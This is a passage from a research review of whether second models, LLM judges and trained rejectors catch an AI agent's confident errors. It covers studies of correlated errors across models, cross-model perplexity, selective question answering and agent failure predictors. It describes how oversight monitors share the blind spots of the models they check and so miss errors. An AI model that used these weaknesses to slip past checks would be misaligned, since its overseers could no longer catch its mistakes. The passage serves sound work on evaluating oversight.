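*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model in this way and shows that using diverse methods lowers the chance of joint failure. If the second method had trouble with a different tenth of the coding tasks, both agents would fail on only 0.09% of tasks, fewer than if their failures were independent. A rejector might benefit from this effect, because judging whether a patch will fail is a different task from writing one.

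### Language models choose the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

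Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when the researchers controlled for both factors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

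Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which doesn't show how often both are wrong. Such agreement matters most when one model checks another by comparing answers. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as the judge and marking the others against its answers. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it counted shared wrong answers as right. It underestimated stronger models, because it marked them down wherever they were right and the judge was wrong.

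### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models fail together. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

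k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges were therefore worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges at this correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The majority verdict was no more accurate than the best single judge. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items.

A second judge would still have been useful in this setting. Each judge was wrong on about 32% of items, so the joint-failure formula implies that a second judge was right on about 41% of the first one's errors, compared with 68% if their errors had been independent.

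Kohli argues that shared difficulty explains little of the overlap. Sorting the items by how much the 100 people disagreed accounted for only 7% to 14% of the shortfall from independent voting. But the items people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models. A phrase could cause every model to err without confusing any person. That phrase would still be difficult in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, so difficulty as they define it could explain much more of the overlap.

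Kohli also estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That estimate comes from drawing labels at random from the 100 given to each item, so it includes only correlation caused by the items themselves. Real people who share training or habits might be less independent.

Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. These correlations are better evidence of shared blind spots than the matching forecasts from Kaddour and colleagues' three coding agents, because overconfidence alone could make forecasts match.

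### Do other models repeat the most confident errors?

Kohli counted all errors alike, but the test for decorrelation concerns confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) come closer to that test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two decision models, which output only probabilities, with three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All five judged the same essays, dialogues and answers against written criteria, and the researchers treated human ratings as correct. The language models reason before they answer and the decision models don't, so the two kinds may fail on different inputs.

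Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors of Jev, one of the decision models, from each of seven datasets. The three language models also judged these 84 cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer. To estimate how many would match if the errors were independent, the researchers counted how often each language model gave that answer on other cases with the same criterion and human rating, which was about 50%. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the language models matched 86.5% of the confident errors, against an expected 48%.

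The language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident. This limits what a cascade can gain, because the first model's confident verdicts never reach the second model. With Jev first and one of these language models second, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the threshold was chosen with hindsight.

Some of these errors may be disagreements about standards. Jev made 72 of its 84 confident errors on datasets with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed in 62 of those 72 cases. Raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, as Rao and Callison-Burch suggest. All the models would then give the same "wrong" answer because they had read the same incomplete instructions. Models might share fewer confident errors in coding than in grading essays, because a patch that charges customers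 tax twice is wrong by anyone's standard.

### When two models accept the same false claim

A developer who uses a second model to check the first usually looks only at the cases where they disagree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies the errors this misses. Fifteen open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judged the same true and false claims from five datasets. The paper measures *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept.

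Each model's verdict on a claim came either from its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true or from a probe trained on its activations. With both methods set to accept the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes.

Reading the activations made the verdicts more accurate but no more independent. In the joint-failure formula, the part of false agreement due to error rates fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

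Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, did not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues used two types of probe. One compares the average activations for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

| Type of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
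|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The correlation fell in both rows, but it accounts for only about half of false agreement, so total false agreement changed by less than one percentage point. Two of the families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, which made pairs from different families look worse. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who built the models.

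#### A lower limit that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, and developers often don't. Gorbett and colleagues propose a lower limit on false agreement, the *consistency floor*, that doesn't require this knowledge. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The floor is the share of pairs on which this happens.

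Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Because these verdicts are consistent, they look the same as agreement on the truth.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher floor is possible without labels or further assumptions. Without labels, the only upper limit is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is usually too high to be useful.

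In practice, the proportion of shared errors that the floor captured varied widely. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "Yes", the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement between answers, depending on the dataset, and for 5% to 77% between probes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the floor could establish only that at least 2% to 11% were.

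The floor is least informative about models that rarely contradict themselves. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently would lower the floor towards zero but might not make the model more accurate.

#### A classifier for shared errors

The floor also can't be used to identify which of the claims that both models accept are shared errors. To find these errors, Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the two models' activations, using claims labelled true or false. Its AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from the same dataset, but only 0.64 to 0.66 when they trained it on four datasets and tested it on the fifth.

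The classifier did equally well with the activations of only one of the two models, so it wasn't relying on a relationship between them. Logistic probes trained only to separate true claims from false ones reached 0.90 on the same claims. In this experiment, a more accurate probe on one model found shared errors better than a specialised classifier using both.

The models had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, and the claims came from existing datasets. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output, as a patch reviewer does.

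### Second models that do catch confident errors

Other experiments show that a second model can notice errors about which the first gives no warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let one model answer a question and then had a second model read the answer. They recorded the probability that the second model gave to each token of the answer and combined these into a measure called *cross-model perplexity*:

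exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t),

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the second model's probability for token t. If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token 0.01, the perplexity is 100. A high value means that the second model would have been unlikely to write this answer. The method needs no record of past errors and no generated text from the second model.

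On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity detected the first model's errors better than that model's own entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The average AUROC over 15 pairs of models was 0.73 for cross-model perplexity and 0.59 for entropy. The gap was largest when Qwen2.5-7B read OLMo-7B's answers. OLMo's entropy detected its own errors no better than chance (0.50), while Qwen's perplexity reached 0.90.

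These results did not come mainly from using a more capable reader. On MMLU, the AUROC was unrelated to the accuracy gap between the two models, and some of the best results came from pairs of models of similar size but different families.

Gorbett and Jana also sorted the questions into four groups by whether Llama, OLMo, both or neither answered correctly. Llama's average perplexity on OLMo's answers to MMLU questions was about nine times higher where only OLMo was wrong than in the other three groups. OLMo's entropy was almost the same in all four. Part of this contrast follows from the sorting, since a model that answers correctly tends to assign a wrong answer low probability. Perplexity gave no comparable warning where both models were wrong.

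The method works less well when both models lack the same knowledge. On TriviaQA, Qwen and Mistral had almost the same accuracy. Qwen's perplexity on Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. When the models answered TriviaQA questions without a supporting text, the answering model's entropy averaged 0.78, slightly better than the 0.75 for the other model's perplexity. On school mathematics problems, perplexity reached only 0.62, against 0.58 for entropy.

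How the second model is used also makes a large difference. Among pairs with a clear difference in accuracy, asking the second model whether the first model's answer was right gave an AUROC of 0.52 on MMLU, close to chance. Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers gave 0.76 on MMLU and 0.90 on the mathematics problems, though this requires much more computation. A model may therefore be able to solve a problem but still judge another model's solution poorly.

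#### Errors that sampling misses

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied answers that a model repeats each time it is asked. They sampled answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Their score is the average similarity among a model's own answers minus the similarity of those answers to the other models' answers. For example, similarities of 0.95 and 0.40 give a score of 0.55.

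They then selected the 5% of answers on which each model was most consistent with itself. Within this group, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones. This is close to the earlier test for a useful signal S, with the actor's confidence held nearly constant. But the researchers pooled ten datasets for this comparison, so part of the difference may come from some datasets being harder than others.

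Adding cross-model disagreement to self-consistency also improved the average AUROC on every dataset, with the same number of sampled answers. The largest gain was 0.15, on questions that require combining several documents. On a set of short factual questions, the AUROC for GPT-4o rose from 0.59 to 0.70. But accuracy often improved only slightly. When the five open models answered only the 80% of questions they were most certain about, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 69.0% to 70.2%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it fell from 75.0% to 73.0%.

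Hamidieh and colleagues found that the signal works best when a question has one correct answer and the models make different mistakes. A news article has many good summaries, so two models can disagree when both are right. Models that have all learned the same falsehood will agree on it.

### How correlated errors and useful second opinions fit together

These findings are compatible, because a correlation well above zero still leaves many errors unshared. For example, suppose the agent is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, a second system is wrong on 50, and the developer reviews every case where they disagree.

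| | Independent errors | Correlation of about 0.3 | Maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Only the agent wrong | 95 | 75 | 50 |
| Only the second system wrong | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Cases for review | 140 | 100 | 50 |
| Error rate among the other cases | 0.6% | 2.8% | 5.3% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the two systems share five times as many errors as they would if their errors were independent. A developer who assumed independence would expect an error rate of 0.6% after review but get 2.8%. The second system still exposes 75 of the agent's 100 errors. Even at the maximum overlap, it would expose 50 because it is more accurate than the agent.

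Whether a second model catches an error also depends on the kind of error. If the agent's training data didn't cover how a payment library works, a model trained on different data may detect the resulting mistake. If a misleading function name would cause the same error in any model trained on public code, a second model will probably accept the same patch. Gorbett and Jana's signal responded to errors of the first kind. Rao and Callison-Burch's language models may have repeated Jev's errors because all the models lacked the same information about how the raters judged.

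The overall correlation between two systems' errors doesn't show whether the second system catches the first's confident errors. Suppose low confidence flags 40 of an agent's 100 errors, and a second system catches 75 of the 100. If the second system's misses are unrelated to the agent's confidence, it catches 45 of the 60 confident errors, and 15 go undetected. If all 25 of its misses are confident errors, 25 go undetected. If all 25 are among the 40 flagged errors, none do. The correlation between the two systems' errors is about 0.3 in all three cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare how often the second system catches the agent's confident errors with how often it catches the agent's other errors.

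## Does a rejector trained on error labels catch the errors the model misses?

The most direct way to catch an actor's confident errors is to train a rejector on records of which past answers were wrong. Researchers have tried this on question answering, video games and language-model agents. They nearly always measured the rejector's performance over all cases, so a good result may come from catching errors that the actor's own low confidence would have flagged anyway.

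### An early result in question answering

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage, using only questions from the SQuAD dataset. For each test they mixed 4,000 new SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

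The rejector was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of BERT's answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. It was trained on labels showing whether BERT had correctly answered each of 3,200 questions outside BERT's training data. In one version, all the questions came from SQuAD. In the other, half came from an unfamiliar dataset that was not used in the test.

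| Score used to decide which questions to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Rejector trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Rejector trained on SQuAD and unfamiliar questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

BERT gives the same answers in every row, so the gain comes entirely from ranking them better. The better rejector closes 29% of the gap between ranking by BERT's confidence and a perfect ranking at 80% accuracy, and 18% at 90% accuracy.

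Five of the seven inputs are BERT's own probabilities, so this rejector is far from independent of BERT. When Kamath and colleagues removed those five, coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 24.6%, about half the coverage from using BERT's confidence alone. Removing only the passage length lowered it to 51.7%.

Passage length is useful because it helps identify the dataset. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. As in the payment module, one confidence value covered two groups with different error rates. When all the test questions came from a single source, the rejector was hardly better than BERT's confidence. It had apparently learned which kinds of question BERT tends to get wrong, but much less about which individual answers were wrong.

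Kamath and colleagues also got this gain without error labels. They ran BERT 30 times on each question with random parts of the network switched off and averaged its confidence, which gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the rejector. Giving the rejector these averages as inputs raised its coverage to 60.0%.

A rejector can raise coverage at a fixed accuracy without catching more errors. The perfect ordering's coverage of 74.9% implies that BERT answered about 60% of the test questions correctly. From that, we can calculate how many of its right and wrong answers were accepted or rejected.

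| At 80% accuracy | BERT's own confidence | Better rejector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of BERT's right answers that the system gives | 64% | 75% |
| Share of BERT's errors that the system lets through | 24% | 28% |

At this setting, the rejector lets through slightly more of BERT's errors because it answers more questions at the same error rate, but it withholds fewer right answers. A developer could instead keep coverage the same and use the better ranking to reduce errors. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate fell from 20.5% to 18.5%.

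### Trained rejectors that did no better than plain confidence

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, tested similar rejectors on 17 datasets for answering questions, spotting duplicate questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The actor was again BERT, and the error labels came from held-out examples of its training dataset. Two of the rejectors were random forests that received BERT's probabilities and simple features such as text length. They usually ranked familiar examples slightly better than BERT's confidence did, but the improvement almost disappeared on unfamiliar datasets. On datasets designed to mislead models, they did worse than BERT's confidence.

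These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Varshney and colleagues tested each dataset separately, and Kamath and colleagues' rejector also gained almost nothing when the test questions came from one source.

The random forests helped most on a dataset where BERT labeled pairs of sentences as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". BERT was right 94% of the time when it answered "entailment" and 91% when it answered "contradiction", but only 76% when it answered "neutral". A rejector that received BERT's answer could learn to reject "neutral" answers more often. So here too the gain came from a group in which BERT's confidence was misleading.

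A third rejector was a second copy of BERT that read the full text of each example and learned to predict whether the first BERT would be right. It had more information about the input than the other rejectors but did not receive the first BERT's probabilities, and it ranked cases worse than the first BERT's confidence alone on nearly every dataset. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the texts BERT gets right and wrong look too similar for a model to separate them directly. Later rejectors often take the actor's confidence as an input. For example, the small network in *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) receives the classifier's confidence along with scores for how unusual the input is.

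Researchers have also disagreed about rejectors built into the actor. *SelectiveNet* (2019) introduced an image classifier with an extra output that decides whether to accept each prediction and is trained together with the rest of the network. It reported the highest accuracy to date for a given rate of abstention. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) argues that such methods did well because their training produced a better classifier, and that the selection output contributed little. According to *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024), the experiments showed that it was better to ignore the selection output and use the classifier's highest probability instead.

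This is a reason to read such comparisons carefully, because a system can improve after its designers add a rejector even if the rejector ranks cases badly. But it isn't direct evidence about a rejector trained after the classifier. An integrated rejector learns from the same examples as the classifier, and a large network may make few errors on its own training data, leaving the rejector little to learn from.

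### Blind spots in reinforcement learning

The experiments with BERT included many errors on which BERT's confidence was already low. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) focused on errors that an agent has no warning of. Their example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, it treats an ambulance as ordinary traffic and confidently drives on.

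The idea was tested in two simple games. In one, the agent flies a bird through gaps between pipes and learns to fly high and then swoop down. In the test version, some pipes are copper, and flying high near a low copper pipe is dangerous. The agent can't detect what a pipe is made of. More training wouldn't solve this, because two situations that look identical to the agent require different actions, so it can only learn when to ask for help.

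The rejector was a random forest that received the same inputs as the agent, so it couldn't detect copper either. It could still learn that errors occur near low pipes. For this to work, Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that a blind spot must coincide with something the agent can observe. The rejector was also trained on error labels from the test version of the game, where a simulated expert gave feedback in one of several ways.

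| Feedback used to train the rejector | Average reward | Share of steps on which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent never asks) | −316 | 0% |
| Expert plays, then judges the agent's differing choices | −373 | 5% |
| Expert plays, and every difference counts as an error | −186 | 23% |
| Agent plays, and the expert interrupts bad actions | −125 | 14% |
| None (the agent always asks) | 13 | 100% |

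When the expert objected only to seriously harmful actions, training on interruptions recovered 58% of the reward the agent lost by never asking, and the agent asked on only 14% of steps. Error labels from the right environment were therefore enough, without extra inputs, to prevent many errors that the agent couldn't foresee.

The result in the second row depends heavily on where the labels came from. The expert flew low from the start, so it never entered the dangerous area. It also judged the agent's first few high-flying moves acceptable because they had not yet done any harm. The rejector therefore had no examples of the states in which the agent crashed, and the agent did worse than if it had never asked for help. In the other game, where the agent catches falling fruit, a rejector trained on randomly chosen states found blind spots almost perfectly when the expert was strict. When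 the rejector was trained on demonstrations or interruptions from the same expert, its F1 score (which falls with both missed blind spots and false alarms) was less than half as high.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared their rejector only with never asking for help and always asking. In Trinh and colleagues' coin game, asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain, so a fair test should include random requests at the same rate as the rejector's. It should also include requests based on the agent's own confidence, to check whether low confidence already signaled the errors.

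*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) instead uses an agent's actions to infer what the agent can't perceive. In one simulation, an agent couldn't tell red from green and took 30% of its actions at random. A version of the method that didn't account for random actions attributed them to further blind spots.

### A rejector for language-model agents

An agent's run contains far more evidence than a single answer, because the model produces probabilities for every token at every step. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a rejector on 48 features computed from these probabilities. The features describe how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, its values at the first and last steps, and the run's length. The rejector was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds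 the results and converts the sum into a probability of success. In the version below, training also removed the less useful features.

For most benchmarks, the error labels came from 500 runs. Another language model compared each final answer with the reference answer, and it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked. The researchers trained the rejector on four fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every run.

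| Score | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: AUROC | GPQA: calibration error | GPQA: AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam: calibration error | Humanity's Last Exam: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
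| Token probabilities, all steps | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.414 | 0.649 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| Trained rejector | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA (factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science), the rejector ranked runs better than any score taken directly from the agent, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the best of those scores. All 48 of the rejector's features come from the agent's own probabilities, so these must have contained signs of failure that the simpler confidence scores didn't use. The rejector also did better, and more consistently, than five other trained models, including neural networks that read the raw sequence of probabilities. The more flexible models overfitted because there were so few labelled runs.

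The results were different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The rejector's calibration error was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for stated confidence, but its AUROC was only 0.644, compared with 0.614. The gain over the best baseline was 0.016, less than the standard deviation of the rejector's result across repetitions (0.020).

The rejector may have learned little here except how often the agent fails, which is enough for good calibration but not for ranking. Even that is useful. Suppose an agent gets only 10% of questions right, and the penalty is 4 for an error and 1 for a review. Answering every question gives an average penalty of 3.6, compared with 1 for deferring every question, so the agent should defer them all. But a rejector that has learned only the success rate can't identify which tenth of the answers is right, and a one-sentence instruction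 to defer on this kind of question would work just as well.

One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They trained the rejector on MMLU-Pro, a different set of exam questions, and applied it unchanged to Humanity's Last Exam. The AUROC was 0.645, the same as with labels from the exam itself, but the calibration error was 0.504. The rejector had learned from the exam's own labels how often the agent fails there, but those labels did not improve its ranking.

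The comparison with temperature scaling also makes the 48 features look more important for calibration than they are. Applied to a single probability of success, temperature scaling can pull a high score down towards 0.5 but never below it. On an exam where few answers are right, that leaves a large calibration error, probably close to the 0.436 in the table. A rescaling that could also shift scores below 0.5 might have removed most of the remaining error using only the agent's original confidence.

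### Hard tasks and bad runs

When Zhang and colleagues pooled seven benchmarks, the rejector with all 48 features reached an AUROC of 0.843, compared with at most 0.788 on any single benchmark. Runs from a mix of benchmarks are easier to rank because some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a rejector can do well by recognising which benchmark a run came from. Five features describing only the number of steps and the amount of text were enough to reach 0.783.

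The same thing can happen within one benchmark. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 success-failure pairs, 82 of which combine runs of different tasks. A score equal to each task's failure rate orders 81 of those 82 pairs correctly and ties on the 18 same-task pairs, each of which counts as half. Its AUROC is 0.90, although it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task.

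To separate the two abilities, they calculated a *within-task AUROC*, which uses only pairs of one successful and one failed run by the same model on the same task. In large collections of runs, these make up less than 0.1% of pairs, so they barely affect the usual pooled AUROC.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate, without looking at the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
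| Llama 3 agents, after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3 agents, after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Qwen3-Coder agent, after 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| EarlyEval, a published monitor, at the end of Qwen3-Coder's runs | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |

The predictors in the Llama and Qwen rows were trained on the agents' behaviour, such as message length, error reports and repeated actions. Probes on two other models' internal activations did no better in the first ten turns, with average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. For one of these models, the sample was large enough to rule out an average above about 0.55.

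Failures were easier to recognise later in a run and in weaker models. Among 17 models on another benchmark, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. There were only about 1,000 pairs across all the models, so the figures for single models are rough. If the trend is real, results from older agents will overstate how much a rejector can help current ones.

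Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to find out when it helps to stop an unpromising attempt and use the computation elsewhere. In one collection of runs, stopping after five turns helped only if the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with more recent agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Seven models each attempted the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified once, so comparing runs on the same issue means comparing different models. The predictors read the text of a run but were not given the issue's description or the model's name. After 20 steps, their pooled AUROC was about 0.62. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the issue reached 0.92.

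Among attempts at the same issue, the predictors' AUROC was about 0.61, while ranking the attempts by which model made them gave 0.72. The predictors also ranked pairs of attempts worse than chance (0.42) when the generally weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed. They had apparently learned to recognise the weaker models' style. After Shi and Assunção accounted for the issue's difficulty and the model's identity, adding a predictor changed the pooled AUROC by an amount statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 configurations tested.

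#### Does this matter for deferral?

A developer deciding whether to review a patch doesn't need to know why it might be wrong. If the agent usually fails on the payment module, its payment patches are worth reviewing even if nothing in a particular run looks suspicious. The within-task test is therefore too strict a measure of whether a rejector is useful. It matters more for deciding whether to stop a run or retry the same task.

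If a rejector learns only how difficult a task is, though, it doesn't need to examine the agent's work. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that used only the problem statement and reached an AUROC of 0.786 on new SWE-bench Verified tasks. A separated rejector of that kind could decide whether to defer before the agent starts.

Difficulty also leaves much unexplained. In a separate set of repeated runs by two Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the issue and 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. That 42% may be pure chance before a run starts, but a sufficiently good reviewer could still tell whether the finished patch works. Most of the predictors above had to judge unfinished runs from general features of the agent's behaviour, so their failure doesn't show that a rejector which reads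 or tests the finished patch would fail too.

### The missing comparison

A rejector that detects only difficulty can score very well and still miss every confident error. Shi and Assunção describe a hypothetical case where half of all issues are easy and half are hard, and an agent solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. In 1,000 attempts, it fails on 50 easy issues and 450 hard ones. A rejector that flags every hard issue and no easy ones has an AUROC of 0.90 and catches 90% of the failures, but misses all 50 failures on easy issues.

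How many confident errors the rejector catches depends on the agent's own confidence, which their example leaves out. The same rejector could therefore catch different numbers of confident errors for two agents with the same failures.

| | Errors made with high confidence | Confident errors that the rejector catches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is confident only on easy issues | 50 | 0 |
| Agent is equally confident on every issue | 500 | 450 |

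The rejector adds nothing for the first agent, which would already have deferred the hard issues, but it is very valuable for the second. Real coding agents may be closer to the second case, since Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' forecasts before starting work were only slightly better than chance at ranking hard tasks. But the pooled AUROC is 0.90 in both cases, so it doesn't show which agent the rejector helps.

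The main gap in the evidence from this section's studies is that none of them reports how often the rejector misses the actor's confident errors, separately from the actor's other errors. Kamath and colleagues came close, but the errors they sampled were ones about which the rejector was confident, and BERT may not have been. The two 2026 studies of task difficulty didn't compare their predictors with the agents' stated confidence. Gorbett and colleagues' classifier has a different target, false claims that two models both accept.

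Fedorova and colleagues' results on Qwen's reasoning are closer to the evidence needed, because labelled examples revealed errors that the score did not. But those scores were between 70% and 80%, and an actor's most damaging errors may have scores of 95% or above.

Most of these researchers could have made the comparison with data they already had. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, recorded each agent's stated confidence, the rejector's score and the outcome, which is all the test for decorrelation requires. With 500 runs per benchmark, the counts would often have been too small to detect a moderate difference, so they would have needed to combine benchmarks and control for differences in difficulty.

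Faulty labels would also matter more in this comparison than in an overall score. When Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of the rejector's most confident errors on trivia questions, 62% were acceptable answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Suppose an actor gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge mislabels 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge will record 140 errors, 45 of which are right answers. A good rejector should accept those 45, but each would count as a miss, and many would probably also count as confident errors by the actor.

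## Does the gain come from separation, from error labels or from extra information?

A separate rejector usually differs from the actor's self-judgement in three ways. It has different weights (the numbers a model learns in training), it was trained on error labels, and it may receive evidence the actor never had. If it predicts errors better than the actor's confidence does, any of these differences could be the reason. Only the difference in weights requires a second model, because a developer can train the actor on error labels or show it more evidence.

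Several studies vary some of these factors and hold the others roughly constant. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) and *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models predict their own errors better than other models do. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Ashutosh Hathidara) trained an agent's stated confidence on error labels. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared that kind of training with a separate classifier. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) changed what the evaluator could see.

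| Study | Weights | Error labels | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Differ | Mostly the same | Same |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Differ | Same | Same question, but each model's own internal states |
| Hathidara | Same model, before and after training | Differ | Same |
| Damani and colleagues | Differ | Same kind | Almost the same |
| Park and Choi | Differ in part | None | Differs |

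### Does another model judge the answers better?

Xiao and colleagues trained two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, but always predicting success would do about as well, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly. The AUROCs, which are more informative, were 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen, both well above chance. If Llama had useful information about its own abilities that Qwen lacked, it should have predicted better than Qwen.

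When the predictors also had Llama's answer as input, Qwen did much better than Llama, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen itself answers more of these exam questions correctly.

Their results for a smaller actor, Llama3.1-8B, let us roughly separate the effect of weights from the effect of labels. The table combines AUROCs from several of their experiments. The judge read the answer in all of them.

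| Judge of Llama3.1-8B's answers | Without error labels | Trained on error labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B itself | 0.717 | 0.775 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.819 | 0.857 |

Error labels added 0.04 to 0.06 AUROC, and replacing Llama with Qwen added 0.08 to 0.10. Labels mattered more for Llama3-70B. Training it on its own errors raised its AUROC from 0.584 to 0.788, and using Qwen2.5-72B instead added another 0.09. So the contribution of each factor varies.

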